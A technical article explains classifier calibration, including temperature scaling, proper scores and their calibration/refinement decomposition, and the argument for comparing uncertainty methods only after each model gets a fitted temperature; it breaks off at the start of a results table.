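# Fair comparison of uncertainty-aware classifiers: matching temperature calibration and training recipes

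## How a classifier states its confidence, and how temperature scaling corrects it

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by the animal in them, brain scans by type of tumor, or chat messages into harmful and harmless. Most classifiers also give each class a probability, which people use to decide which cases to leave to the model and which to review themselves. These probabilities are often systematically too high or too low. Researchers have proposed many loss functions and training procedures to make them more trustworthy, and the usual evidence for a proposal is a comparison with an ordinary classifier. How much that comparison proves depends on whether the ordinary classifier had the same data, training recipe and amount of tuning, and whether anyone corrected its probabilities after training, which takes little compute. The best-known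 correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number.

### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural network classifier computes one real number for each class, the logit of that class. Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

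pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose that for some photograph a network computes the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, their sum is 11.107, and the probabilities come out as 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The predicted class is cat, and the confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class, is 0.665. Adding the same constant to all three logits would change nothing, because it cancels in the division. Multiplying them does change the probabilities, and temperature scaling makes use of that.

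Developers divide their labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. An optimizer uses the training set to adjust the weights that produce the logits. Developers use the validation set to compare settings and decide when to stop training, and they keep the test set for the final scores. The optimizer adjusts the weights to lower a loss. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The photograph above has a loss of 0.41 if it shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a fox. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so scaling up the logits lowers the loss a little further even on an example that the network already gets right.

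### Scoring the probabilities

A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence should be correct. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 calibration experiments, distinguishes two forms of this requirement. The weaker form, top-class calibration, applies only to the confidence, while the stronger form, full calibration, applies to the whole list of probabilities. Under full calibration, among all photographs with the output (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), 66.5% should show cats, 24.5% dogs and 9% foxes.

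Three numbers dominate the tables in this literature. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is cross-entropy again, averaged over the n examples of the test set:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the true class of example i. It rewards a high probability on the class that actually occurred, and there is no upper limit to what a single confident mistake can cost. The Brier score replaces the logarithm with a squared distance:

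Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

where yᵢₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It rewards probabilities near 1 on the true class and near 0 elsewhere, and no example can cost more than 2. (The photograph costs 0.180 if it shows a cat, 1.330 if a fox.)

Expected calibration error (ECE) works differently. The analyst sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, commonly fifteen bins of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

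ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. A bin that holds 200 of 1,000 predictions, with average confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.80, adds 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the total. ECE rewards agreement between confidence and accuracy within each bin and nothing else, and its value depends on how the analyst draws the bins.

NLL and the Brier score are proper scores, which means that on average the true probabilities get the best result. Both measure how well a model tells the classes apart as well as how well it is calibrated. *Probability calibration*, a chapter in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a model with a lower (better) Brier score may be worse calibrated than another if it is much better at telling the classes apart.

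### Fitting the temperature

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought temperature scaling into common use as a correction for neural networks. The procedure starts with a network already trained by any method. The user freezes its weights, runs it once on labelled examples not used in training, and records the logits and true class for each. The user then finds the single number T > 0 that minimizes the NLL on these examples when every logit is divided by T. For each new input, the user divides the logits by that same T before applying the softmax. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, T above 1 flattens them, and T below 1 sharpens them.

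The temperature has to be fitted on held-out examples because a network does better on its training data than on new data. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a temperature fitted on the training data would therefore leave the probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues fitted it on the same validation set used for choosing settings. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of models whose users act on a confidence threshold, set aside every fifth row of each validation split for calibration before training and excluded those rows from both training and the results.

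In an invented example, a network gives each of ten held-out photographs the logits (2, 1, 0) for cat, dog and fox. Five of the photographs show cats, three show dogs and two show foxes. At T = 1, the network's confidence in "cat" is 0.665, but only half the photographs show cats, so the network is overconfident.

| T | cat | dog | fox | NLL on the ten photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1.543 |
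| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.108 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.030 |
| 4 | 0.419 | 0.327 | 0.254 | 1.044 |

The minimum lies near T = 2.15, where the probabilities are about 0.495, 0.310 and 0.195. At that point, the average logit of the true classes (here 1.3) equals the average logit weighted by the model's probabilities. This equality holds at the optimum for any data set.

"Cat" is the top class in every row of the table. Dividing by a positive number cannot change the order of the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same at every T. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never alters a prediction. They also show that using the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the logits gives exactly the same result, which is convenient when a model returns only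 probabilities.

The search for T is easy because the NLL is convex in 1/T. Write β for 1/T. The loss on one example is then

ln Σₖ exp(βzₖ) − β · (logit of the true class)

The second term is linear in β. The second derivative of the first term is the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities, and a variance is never negative. The curve therefore never bends downward, and neither does an average of such curves, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. Guo and colleagues found the minimum in about ten iterations of a standard solver, which took a fraction of a second.

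Mattei and Loureiro show that the NLL has a unique minimum in T provided that the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples. If it makes none, the NLL keeps falling as T shrinks toward zero, pushing the classifier's confidence toward 100%. This can happen by chance when the calibration set is small. They suggest forbidding values of T below 1 or adding a little regularization, but the first remedy also prevents any correction of an underconfident network.

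### Overconfident networks in 2017, and some cautious ones since

Guo and colleagues' paper became famous for finding that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small images in 100 classes, a five-layer LeNet (a design from 1998) had an error rate of 44.9% and an ECE of 4.85%. A much newer 110-layer ResNet had an error rate of only 27.8%, but its ECE was 16.5% because its average confidence was far above its accuracy. In further experiments, calibration got worse with depth and width, with batch normalization (a technique that stabilizes training by rescaling a network's internal signals), and with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues do not claim that these are causes.

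The mechanism it offers is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower the cross-entropy further only by raising the network's confidence. In the later epochs of training one ResNet, the NLL on test images got worse while the test error still fell, from 29% to 27%, so the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its predicted classes.

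Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with five other corrections on 19 pairs of network and data set, covering images and text. Temperature scaling removed most of the miscalibration with a single parameter. Some of the results follow.

| Data set and network | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.498 | 1.044 | 27.83% |
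| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.329 | 0.210 | 6.21% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 6.28% | 1.99% | 0.934 | 0.889 | 22.57% |
| 20 News, averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 0.795 | 0.739 | 20.06% |
| Reuters, averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.102 | 0.099 | 2.97% |

The table has one column for the error rate because temperature scaling does not change it. On Reuters, the classifier was already almost calibrated before scaling. More flexible methods did not do better on the image datasets. Matrix scaling replaces T with a full matrix and an offset for each class, which gives it 10,100 parameters on CIFAR-100. Fitting them to 5,000 validation images left the ResNet with an ECE of 25.5% and an error rate of 38.8%. Vector scaling, which uses a separate factor for each class, learned nearly equal factors, so its results were close to those of a single temperature.

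Overconfidence is still common. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on deciding whether a text was unsafe, and all six were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items cut the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Classifiers can also be underconfident. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, Sharma (2026) trained two kinds of network to sort brain MRI images into three types of tumor and a no-tumor class, five times each with different random seeds. There were 4,979 images for training, 1,109 for validation and 1,112 for testing. The networks were about 96% accurate, but their stated confidence was lower. The temperature fitted on the validation images averaged 0.62, which multiplies every logit by about 1.6. For the logits (2, 1, 0), this would raise the confidence from 0.665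 to 0.807. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from about 0.066 to 0.020 for one architecture and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the other, without changing accuracy.

Sharma connects the underconfidence with label smoothing, a training option that sets the target probability for the true class below 100%. With four classes and the study's smoothing strength of 0.1, the usual formula gives a target of 92.5%, which is lower than the accuracy these networks reached. This is consistent with Sharma's explanation, but the study includes no run without smoothing to confirm it. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) also found recent image models underconfident on ImageNet. Fitting a temperature to one of them, ConvNeXt, reduced its ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. Mattei and Loureiro recount that the statistician David Cox described the pattern in 1958, when he used the same multiplier, β, to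 test the calibration of yes-or-no forecasts. A β above 1 means that the probabilities vary in the right direction but "do not vary enough".

### Correcting afterwards, or training differently

Temperature scaling is a post-hoc method. Berta and colleagues define post-hoc calibration as using held-out data to learn a function that maps a trained, frozen classifier's probabilities to better ones. Train-time methods instead change how the classifier is trained. Some replace the cross-entropy loss, as focal loss does by giving less weight to examples that the network already gets right, while others keep it and add a penalty for miscalibration. *Beyond Classification* (2023), a paper on calibration in object detection, lists two advantages of train-time methods: they need no held-out set, and earlier work had found them better than post-hoc methods at handling data that differ from the training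 data.

The two approaches can be combined. A network trained with focal loss still produces logits, so anyone can fit a temperature to them. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) applies five post-hoc corrections, including temperature scaling, to every train-time method in its comparison. *Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes a new loss, instead lists temperature scaling as a rival method alongside cross-entropy and focal loss, which suggests that a user must choose one.

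A comparison can also apply temperature scaling to only one side. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) compares its own classifier, also called VOLTA, with ten established methods. VOLTA gets a temperature fitted after training, but of the ten other methods only the one called "temperature scaling" does. VOLTA also uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the other methods in the image experiments use a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports an ECE of 0.010 for VOLTA and 0.094 for SWAG, a method that averages over several sets of weights. The ablation study reports 0.024 for a version of VOLTA with more components. Some of the gap between VOLTA and SWAG may well come from the method itself, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

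When a paper proposes a new loss, the problem usually takes a simpler form. Suppose a paper reports that its loss gives the 110-layer ResNet an ECE of 5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 16.5% for the same network trained with cross-entropy, and presents this as a success. Fitting a temperature to the cross-entropy network takes less than a second of extra computation and lowers its ECE to 1.26%, about a quarter of the new loss's figure. The paper has not measured the ECE of the network trained with the new loss after fitting a temperature to it as well.

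## What one temperature can repair and what it cannot

A new loss can lower a network's NLL by bringing its probabilities closer to the observed frequencies, which a fitted temperature could perhaps have done as well. It can also make the network better at telling cases apart, which no correction after training can do. The NLL combines both effects in a single number, but like every proper score, it can be split exactly into parts that measure them separately.

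### Proper scores

Suppose a photograph has a 0.8 probability of showing a cat, and a forecaster reports that probability as p. The expected NLL is −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p), which is 0.526 at p = 0.7, 0.500 at p = 0.8 and 0.545 at p = 0.9. Its minimum is exactly at p = 0.8, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. Expected absolute error is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 1, so it rewards the forecaster for claiming to be certain when the true probability is only 0.8.

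For the general definition, write S(p, q) for the expected score of someone who reports the probabilities p when the true ones are q. With lower scores being better, S is proper if

S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for all p and q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

### Calibration error and refinement error

Even the perfect forecaster in the cat example has an expected NLL of 0.500, because the outcome is uncertain. Reporting 0.9 adds an avoidable 0.044. The same division works for a whole classifier. Group together all inputs that receive the same output p, and let c be the actual class frequencies in that group. Then

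expected score = average of [S(p, c) − S(c, c)] + average of S(c, c)

The calibration error is the average of S(p, c) − S(c, c), the extra loss from predicting p when the frequencies are c. For the Brier score, this difference is the squared distance between p and c. For NLL, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₖ cₖ ln(cₖ/pₖ), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

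The average of S(c, c) is the refinement error. For NLL, S(c, c) is the entropy of c, −Σₖ cₖ ln cₖ, which is zero if the whole group belongs to one class and largest if all classes are equally common in it. Refinement error is therefore low when the outputs sort the inputs into groups that each belong almost entirely to one class. The meteorologist Frederick Sanders introduced this split for the Brier score in 1963, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to every strictly proper score.

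Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies has no calibration error. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, prove that no calibrated classifier has a worse expected score than this one for a family of scores that includes NLL and Brier.

Post-hoc calibration can reduce only the calibration error. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) has a short proof. Let a function g replace each output p by g(p), and keep the inputs grouped by their original output. The expected score becomes

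average of [S(g(p), c) − S(c, c)] + average of S(c, c)

and g does not occur in the second average. The best possible g replaces every p by its c, which removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, turn this into an equivalent definition: refinement error is the lowest expected score that any post-hoc function can reach.

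It follows that the recalibrated classifier cannot have a lower refinement error than the original. Any further function applied to g(p) is still a function of p, so it cannot beat the best function of p. If g is invertible, the refinement error stays exactly the same, because a later step could always undo g. Temperature scaling is invertible: dividing the new logits by 1/T restores the old ones. A function that gives several different outputs the same new value can raise the refinement error, since it merges groups that the classifier had kept apart. (This is why the CalArena benchmark ranks post-hoc methods by the improvement in a proper score.)

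A single temperature is only one of many possible post-hoc functions, so it may not remove all of the calibration error. This gives a split into three parts:

expected score = [score at T = 1 − score at the best T] + [score at the best T − refinement error] + refinement error

None of the three parts can be negative. The score at the best T (for NLL, the negative of the calibrated log-likelihood) cannot be higher than the score at T = 1, because T = 1 is among the candidates, and it cannot be lower than the score of the best post-hoc function. A gain reported for a new method can come from any of the three parts. If it comes from the part that one temperature removes, the baseline could have achieved the same gain with a fitted temperature.

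### A ranking that reverses

In an invented task, two classes are equally common, and half of the inputs are easy and half are hard. Baseline A uses cross-entropy and model B uses a new loss. Each model assigns one confidence to all easy inputs and another to all hard ones, and both models classify 77.5% of all inputs correctly.

| | Confidence, easy / hard | Accuracy, easy / hard | ECE | NLL | Brier |
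|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.997 / 0.692 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 7.0% | 0.495 | 0.298 |
| B | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0 | 0.486 | 0.318 |
| A at T = 2 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0 | 0.436 | 0.288 |

A paper that reported accuracy, ECE and NLL for the first two rows would present B as the better model, because B is as accurate as A, is perfectly calibrated and has a slightly lower NLL. A's NLL is higher mainly because of its mistakes on easy inputs. They make up only 5% of that group, but each has an NLL of 5.89. A's NLL averages 0.95 × 0.003 + 0.05 × 5.89 = 0.297 over the easy inputs and 0.60 × 0.368 + 0.40 × 1.179 = 0.692 over the hard ones, and the mean of the two is 0.495.

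With two classes, dividing the logits by 2 takes the square root of the odds. A's confidence is 0.997 on easy inputs and 0.692 on hard ones, which is odds of 361 to 1 and 2.25 to 1. Scaling reduces these to 19 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, or confidences of 0.95 and 0.60. These match A's accuracy on each group, and its NLL falls to 0.436. B was calibrated from the start, so its best temperature is 1 and its NLL stays at 0.486, which is now 0.05 higher than A's.

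A wins because it separates easy cases from hard ones better. If a user keeps the more confident half of the predictions and sends the rest to a reviewer, 95% of the kept predictions are right with A and only 90% with B. The same was true before the scaling, when A's probabilities were wrong.

A had the better Brier score even before calibration, because the Brier score caps the penalty for a confident mistake. Two proper scores can disagree about uncalibrated models, since they weigh calibration error differently. Once both models are calibrated, B cannot beat A on any proper score in this example. A's confidences of 0.95 and 0.60 have the same mean as B's 0.90 and 0.65 but lie further apart. For any proper score, S(c, c) is a concave function of c, so spreading the confidences out around the same mean cannot raise its average.

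A single temperature suited A's errors unusually well. A third model, C, has the same accuracies as A but confidences of 0.90 on easy inputs and 0.75 on hard ones. It is underconfident on the easy inputs and overconfident on the hard ones, so a temperature that helps with one group hurts with the other. The best compromise, T ≈ 1.09, moves the confidences to 0.883 and 0.733 but leaves the ECE at 10%.

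| Part of the NLL | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by one temperature | 0.0589 | 0 | 0.0011 |
| Calibration error left over | 0 | 0 | 0.0343 |
| Refinement error | 0.4358 | 0.4863 | 0.4358 |
| Total | 0.4947 | 0.4863 | 0.4712 |

B's reported advantage over A, 0.0084, is a gain of 0.0589 that temperature scaling would have supplied, minus a loss of 0.0505 in refinement. C has the best NLL of the three as trained, but after temperature scaling its NLL is worse than A's, although a more flexible post-hoc function could bring it level with A.

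### When one number is enough

Mattei and Loureiro restate the equality of average logits at the fitted temperature as an equality between the classifier's NLL on the calibration data and its average entropy on the same data. This entropy is the NLL the classifier would have if its own probabilities were true. For model C, both quantities are 0.470 at T ≈ 1.09. Its average uncertainty is therefore right, but it is still too uncertain on easy inputs and too confident on hard ones. A single temperature can satisfy one such equation, but full calibration requires predicted probabilities to match true frequencies at every output.

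A single temperature can sometimes remove all of the calibration error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* analyzes a case with two equally common classes. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, the two distributions have opposite means and the same covariance, and the classifier is linear and better than chance. Its error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and a is what the paper calls the expertise level. A second number, the confidence level, grows in proportion to the weights and does not affect the error rate. The classifier is calibrated exactly when the two levels are equal, so the best temperature T is the confidence level divided by the expertise level. For example, a classifier with expertise level 2 is wrong on 15.9% of inputs. If its confidence level is 4, T = 2 removes the entire calibration error. If one class is more common, the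 correction also needs an added constant.

Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) argue for more flexible functions than a single temperature. They report substantial gains over existing methods of the same family when regularization keeps the extra parameters from overfitting. A train-time method that reduces only the calibration error left after temperature scaling therefore still competes with these post-hoc methods, though they need more calibration data than fitting a single temperature does.

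Calibration can also fail because of the labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) considers tasks on which human annotators disagree, so that the correct answer is a distribution over classes. If the calibration set records only the majority vote, the fitted temperature matches the model's confidence to how often it agrees with the majority. A model can then assign 95% confidence to one class for a text that split the annotators evenly, and the error won't show up in the calibration data.

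### What a temperature does to a single prediction

Raising the temperature always makes a classifier's prediction more uncertain. With β = 1/T, Mattei and Loureiro give the rate of change of the entropy H as

dH/dβ = −β · (variance of the logits under the model's probabilities)

This is never positive, so entropy falls as β rises and grows with T. For the logits (2, 1, 0), entropy is 0.441 at T = 0.5, 0.832 at T = 1 and 1.020 at T = 2, and it approaches ln 3 = 1.099 as T increases. A higher temperature also spreads the probabilities out in the sense of majorisation, a strong ordering of distributions. Most other entropies follow that ordering, so they grow with T too.

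The guarantee covers one prediction at a time. Raising the temperature need not make the predicted class shares more even when they are averaged over many inputs. In language models, which usually apply the temperature separately to each token (a word or piece of a word), lowering it can even increase the entropy of the whole sequence. In Mattei and Loureiro's toy model of two binary tokens, the first is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is almost a coin flip after a 1 and almost certain after a 0. Lowering T makes the first token more likely to be 1, so the second is more often close to a coin flip. When T falls from 1/3 to 1/10, the entropy of the pair rises from 1.058 to 1.077.

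The same paper describes temperature scaling as a projection. Among all distributions q with a given entropy h, temperature scaling finds the one closest to the classifier's output p, as measured by the KL divergence Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ). This divergence equals −h − Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ. Since h is fixed, minimizing the divergence means putting as much weight as possible on classes that are likely under p. The solution has qₖ proportional to pₖ raised to the power β, which is the original prediction at temperature T = 1/β. The theorem requires a unique top class and nonzero probabilities. For instance, the output (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) has an entropy of 0.358. The nearest distribution with an entropy of 0.9 is about (0.117, 0.264, 0.619), reached at T ≈ 2.7.

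In this sense, a temperature changes how uncertain a prediction is and otherwise disturbs it as little as possible. Each input may need a different target entropy, but the procedure fits one T for all of them. Mattei and Loureiro consider it an open question why a single temperature works so well in practice, given that the ideal correction is usually nonlinear even in very simple problems.

### Overlapping classes

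Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that one temperature can fail badly where a change in training succeeds. Their simplest example has k classes arranged in pairs. The inputs are points on a line, and each class is spread evenly over an interval of length 1. The two intervals in a pair overlap by 1 − α, and different pairs lie far apart. In the overlap, each of the two classes has a true probability of 1/2.

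In the overlap, a network that fits its training data perfectly will confidently predict the label of a nearby training point. It gives the other class of the pair a logit about as low as those of the k − 2 impossible classes. Dividing the logits by T cannot lift that class above the impossible ones, so its probability never gets much above 1/k, when it should be 1/2. This alone contributes roughly ½ ln k to the NLL at such points, or about 3.5 with 1,000 classes, whereas the true probabilities would give a total NLL of ln 2 = 0.69.

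The general theorem covers inputs of any dimension, under these assumptions:

- The number of classes k is large, the classes are about equally common, and the training set is larger than some high power of k.
- A fixed share of the classes each overlap with at least one other class, and with no more than a constant number of them. At least 1 − α of the class's probability lies in each overlap, where the overlapping classes are spread roughly evenly.
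- On every training point, the logit of the labelled class exceeds all others by more than ln k, and the other logits differ from each other by at most a constant.
- Around a substantial share of the training points in each overlap, the logit of the labelled class hardly changes within a small neighborhood.

With high probability, the error after temperature scaling is then at least of the order (1 − α − 1/k) ln k. Uniform guessing also gives an error that grows like ln k. The bound holds even if someone who knows the true probabilities picks the temperature. Chidambaram and Ge measure error as the average KL divergence from each input's true class probabilities. This is stricter than calibration error because it also counts failures to tell inputs apart.

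The training change is a version of Mixup, which trains the network on weighted averages of inputs and averages their labels with the same weights. Averages of points from two overlapping classes fall throughout the overlap, so the network learns intermediate probabilities there. The proof mixes d + 1 points at a time, where d is the number of input dimensions. It also assumes that classes that do not overlap lie far apart, and that the mixed points cover nearly all of the data's range without strongly favoring one of the overlapping classes. Outside the covered range, the network's predictions must stay a minimum distance from certainty. Under these assumptions, the error stays below a constant for any number of classes and any α. Mixing d + 1 images is impractical, but Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that ordinary Mixup, which mixes two, is enough for real networks.

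The theorem rules out repair by a single temperature, but not by every post-hoc method. Suppose the two classes in each pair overlap completely and the network always predicts one of the two possible classes. A post-hoc function could learn to split the probability evenly between the predicted class and its partner, which is the correct output, and matrix scaling is flexible enough to do this. All the avoidable loss that remains after temperature scaling is then calibration error, and the refinement error is already as low as it can be.

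The accompanying experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. On CIFAR-100 without added label noise, a network with ordinary training and temperature scaling had an NLL of 5.50, against 2.46 for Mixup. But as T grows, any classifier's probabilities approach 1/k and its NLL approaches ln k, which is 4.61 for 100 classes, so a temperature that minimized the NLL on representative held-out images should not have given 5.50. On synthetic data with two classes, the scaled network had NLLs of 3.73 and 4.30 in the settings with more overlap, where a large enough T would have brought the NLL close to ln 2 = 0.69. Across all nine image settings, scaling lowered the NLL by about 9%, roughly what a temperature of 1.1 would do to a loss dominated by confident mistakes. The search for T appears to have stopped too early.

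Chidambaram and Ge instead attribute the small effect on ECE to having trained the networks to zero training error without weight decay or the usual data augmentation. That may well have made the networks more overconfident, but it cannot explain a score worse than ln k. Mixup might still have beaten a properly fitted temperature, though by less than the published figures suggest.

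## Comparing every method at its best temperature

In the invented example, the model with the new loss looked better only because nobody had corrected the baseline's temperature. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that uncorrected temperatures also distort real rankings, and that researchers should compare likelihoods only after fitting a temperature to every model.

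### The argument

The log-likelihood, which is the NLL with its sign reversed, depends on the temperature as well as on how well a classifier distinguishes the classes. For instance, fitting a temperature cut the NLL of Guo and colleagues' ResNet on CIFAR-100 by 30% without changing any predicted class.

Ordinary training never adjusts a network's temperature on held-out data. The final temperature depends on the number of epochs, the weight decay, label smoothing and anything else that changes the size of the logits. The network can end up overconfident, like most of Guo and colleagues' networks, or underconfident, like Sharma's. Ashukha and colleagues note that ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, tend to have a better temperature than single networks, but that T = 1 is still not the best value for them.

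Finding a nearly optimal temperature takes almost no effort, so researchers have no good reason to compare methods at T = 1, where incidental effects of training influence the result. Ashukha and colleagues write that such a comparison "can potentially produce an arbitrary ranking".

This is literally true for NLL. As T falls toward zero, the NLL of any classifier that makes at least one mistake grows without limit, so each method's NLL can take any value from its minimum upward. Some choice of temperatures can therefore put any set of imperfect methods in any order. The Brier score can vary less, because it approaches twice the error rate as T falls toward zero and 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of classes, as T grows. Researchers don't pick training recipes to produce misleading temperatures, so how often real rankings change is an empirical question.

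The proposed remedy is the calibrated log-likelihood:

CLL = (1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(yᵢ; T*)

where T* is the temperature that maximizes the same average on held-out examples. It scores a model and its calibration step as a single system. Its negative, the calibrated NLL, is the "score at the best T" from the three-part split, and lower values are better.

### Fitting the temperature without a validation set

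CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come with a training set and a test set but no validation set. Researchers can hold out some training images for validation, but then the network learns from fewer images and its scores aren't comparable with those of networks trained on the full set. They can instead split the test set, but then each score is computed on fewer images and is noisier.

Ashukha and colleagues reduce the noise with what they call test-time cross-validation. They randomly divide the test set into two halves, fit T on one half and score the other, and swap the halves. They do this for five random splits and average the results.

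Fitting the temperature on test labels is harmless here because no image influences the temperature used to score it, and one parameter can hardly overfit. By a standard large-sample approximation, fitting p parameters by maximum likelihood on m examples raises the NLL on new data by about p/(2m) above the best achievable value, which is 0.0001 for one temperature and 5,000 images. The procedure would stop being harmless if a researcher used the resulting scores to choose a loss function or a stopping epoch, because the test labels would then influence that choice. Averaging over the five repetitions reduces the noise from how the test set is split, but not the noise from which images are in it, since all five use the same 10,000 images.

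### What changed for ensembles

The experiments cover the main ways of building an ensemble. A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. This takes a lot of compute, so many methods reduce it by building an ensemble from a single training run. Several of these methods are Bayesian. They approximate a probability distribution over the network's weights, then average the predictions of networks whose weights are drawn from it. Ashukha and colleagues tested four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained more than 1,000 networks for the deep ensembles alone.

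The clearest reversal came from test-time augmentation, which gives each ensemble member its own randomly cropped and possibly mirrored copy of the image. On ImageNet, augmentation made deep ensembles more accurate but raised their negative log-likelihood (NLL) at T = 1. After temperature scaling, it improved both accuracy and NLL in the larger ensembles. With 10 members, augmentation reduced the calibrated NLL from 0.805 to 0.793 and the error rate from 20.9% to 20.2%. With 50 members, the calibrated NLL fell from 0.788 to 0.739 and the error rate from 20.6% to 19.4%. But with 5 members, augmentation raised the calibrated NLL from 0.823 to 0.855, so a bad temperature was not the only problem in small ensembles.

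Ashukha and colleagues trace the miscalibration to the extreme crops conventionally used for ImageNet. Milder crops kept the ensemble calibrated, but they report that severe crops can do much better once a temperature is fitted. A researcher who chose crops by uncalibrated likelihood could therefore choose the weaker setting. Averaging a single network's predictions over 50 random crops also gave a calibrated NLL of 0.805, the same as ten separately trained networks without augmentation.

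Temperature scaling also reduced the advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks. The table shows the calibrated NLL on CIFAR-10. Every method except the single network averages ten sets of predictions.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-110 | ResNet-164 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.224 | – | – | 0.119 |
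| K-FAC Laplace | 0.201 | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Variational inference | 0.184 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.127 |
| SWAG | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.148 | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.095 |

On the two ResNets and the WideResNet, dropout, K-FAC Laplace and variational inference are all within 0.006 of a single network with a fitted temperature, and repeated runs of the same method varied by up to 0.005. Much of these methods' apparent advantage on those architectures came from a better temperature. But variational inference and K-FAC Laplace still clearly beat the single network on VGG16, and SWAG beats it on all four architectures, so one temperature per model cannot explain those gains.

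To put such gains on a common scale, Ashukha and colleagues count how many separately trained networks an ensemble needs to match a method's calibrated log-likelihood. They call this number the deep ensemble equivalent. On ImageNet, 50 samples from variational inference matched 1.2 networks, and 50 from K-FAC Laplace matched 1.0. Snapshot ensembles save copies of one network at several points in training, and 50 of these copies matched only 4.2 networks. These figures depend on settings taken mostly from each method's original paper, and the snapshot ensembles were probably poorly tuned.

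Across all these ensembles, accuracy had a correlation above 0.86 with log-likelihood and above 0.95 with calibrated log-likelihood. A large gain in calibrated log-likelihood therefore usually comes with a gain in accuracy. If a paper reports such a gain but no improvement in accuracy, the cause is worth looking for.

### Later uses of the idea

Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, used the calibrated log-likelihood as their measure of uncertainty. They compared ways of turning crowd workers' votes into training labels for four language tasks and concluded that combining several kinds of label gives the most consistently well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. The measure can't quite support that wording, because a high calibrated log-likelihood means that a model's probabilities are good after fitting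 a temperature and gives little information about how well calibrated they were before.

*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) contains a reversal as sharp as the one on ImageNet, though Inoshita and Ueno interpret it differently. The study classified Reddit comments by 28 emotions. Annotators often disagreed about a comment, so the study trained on the full distribution of their votes. It compared a Bayesian sampling method with a single classifier, dropout and a deep ensemble, all built on the same frozen language model. One of its scores was the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures the distance between the model's probabilities and the distribution of annotators' votes, so lower is better.

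| Method | Fitted T | JSD before | JSD after | Brier before | Brier after |
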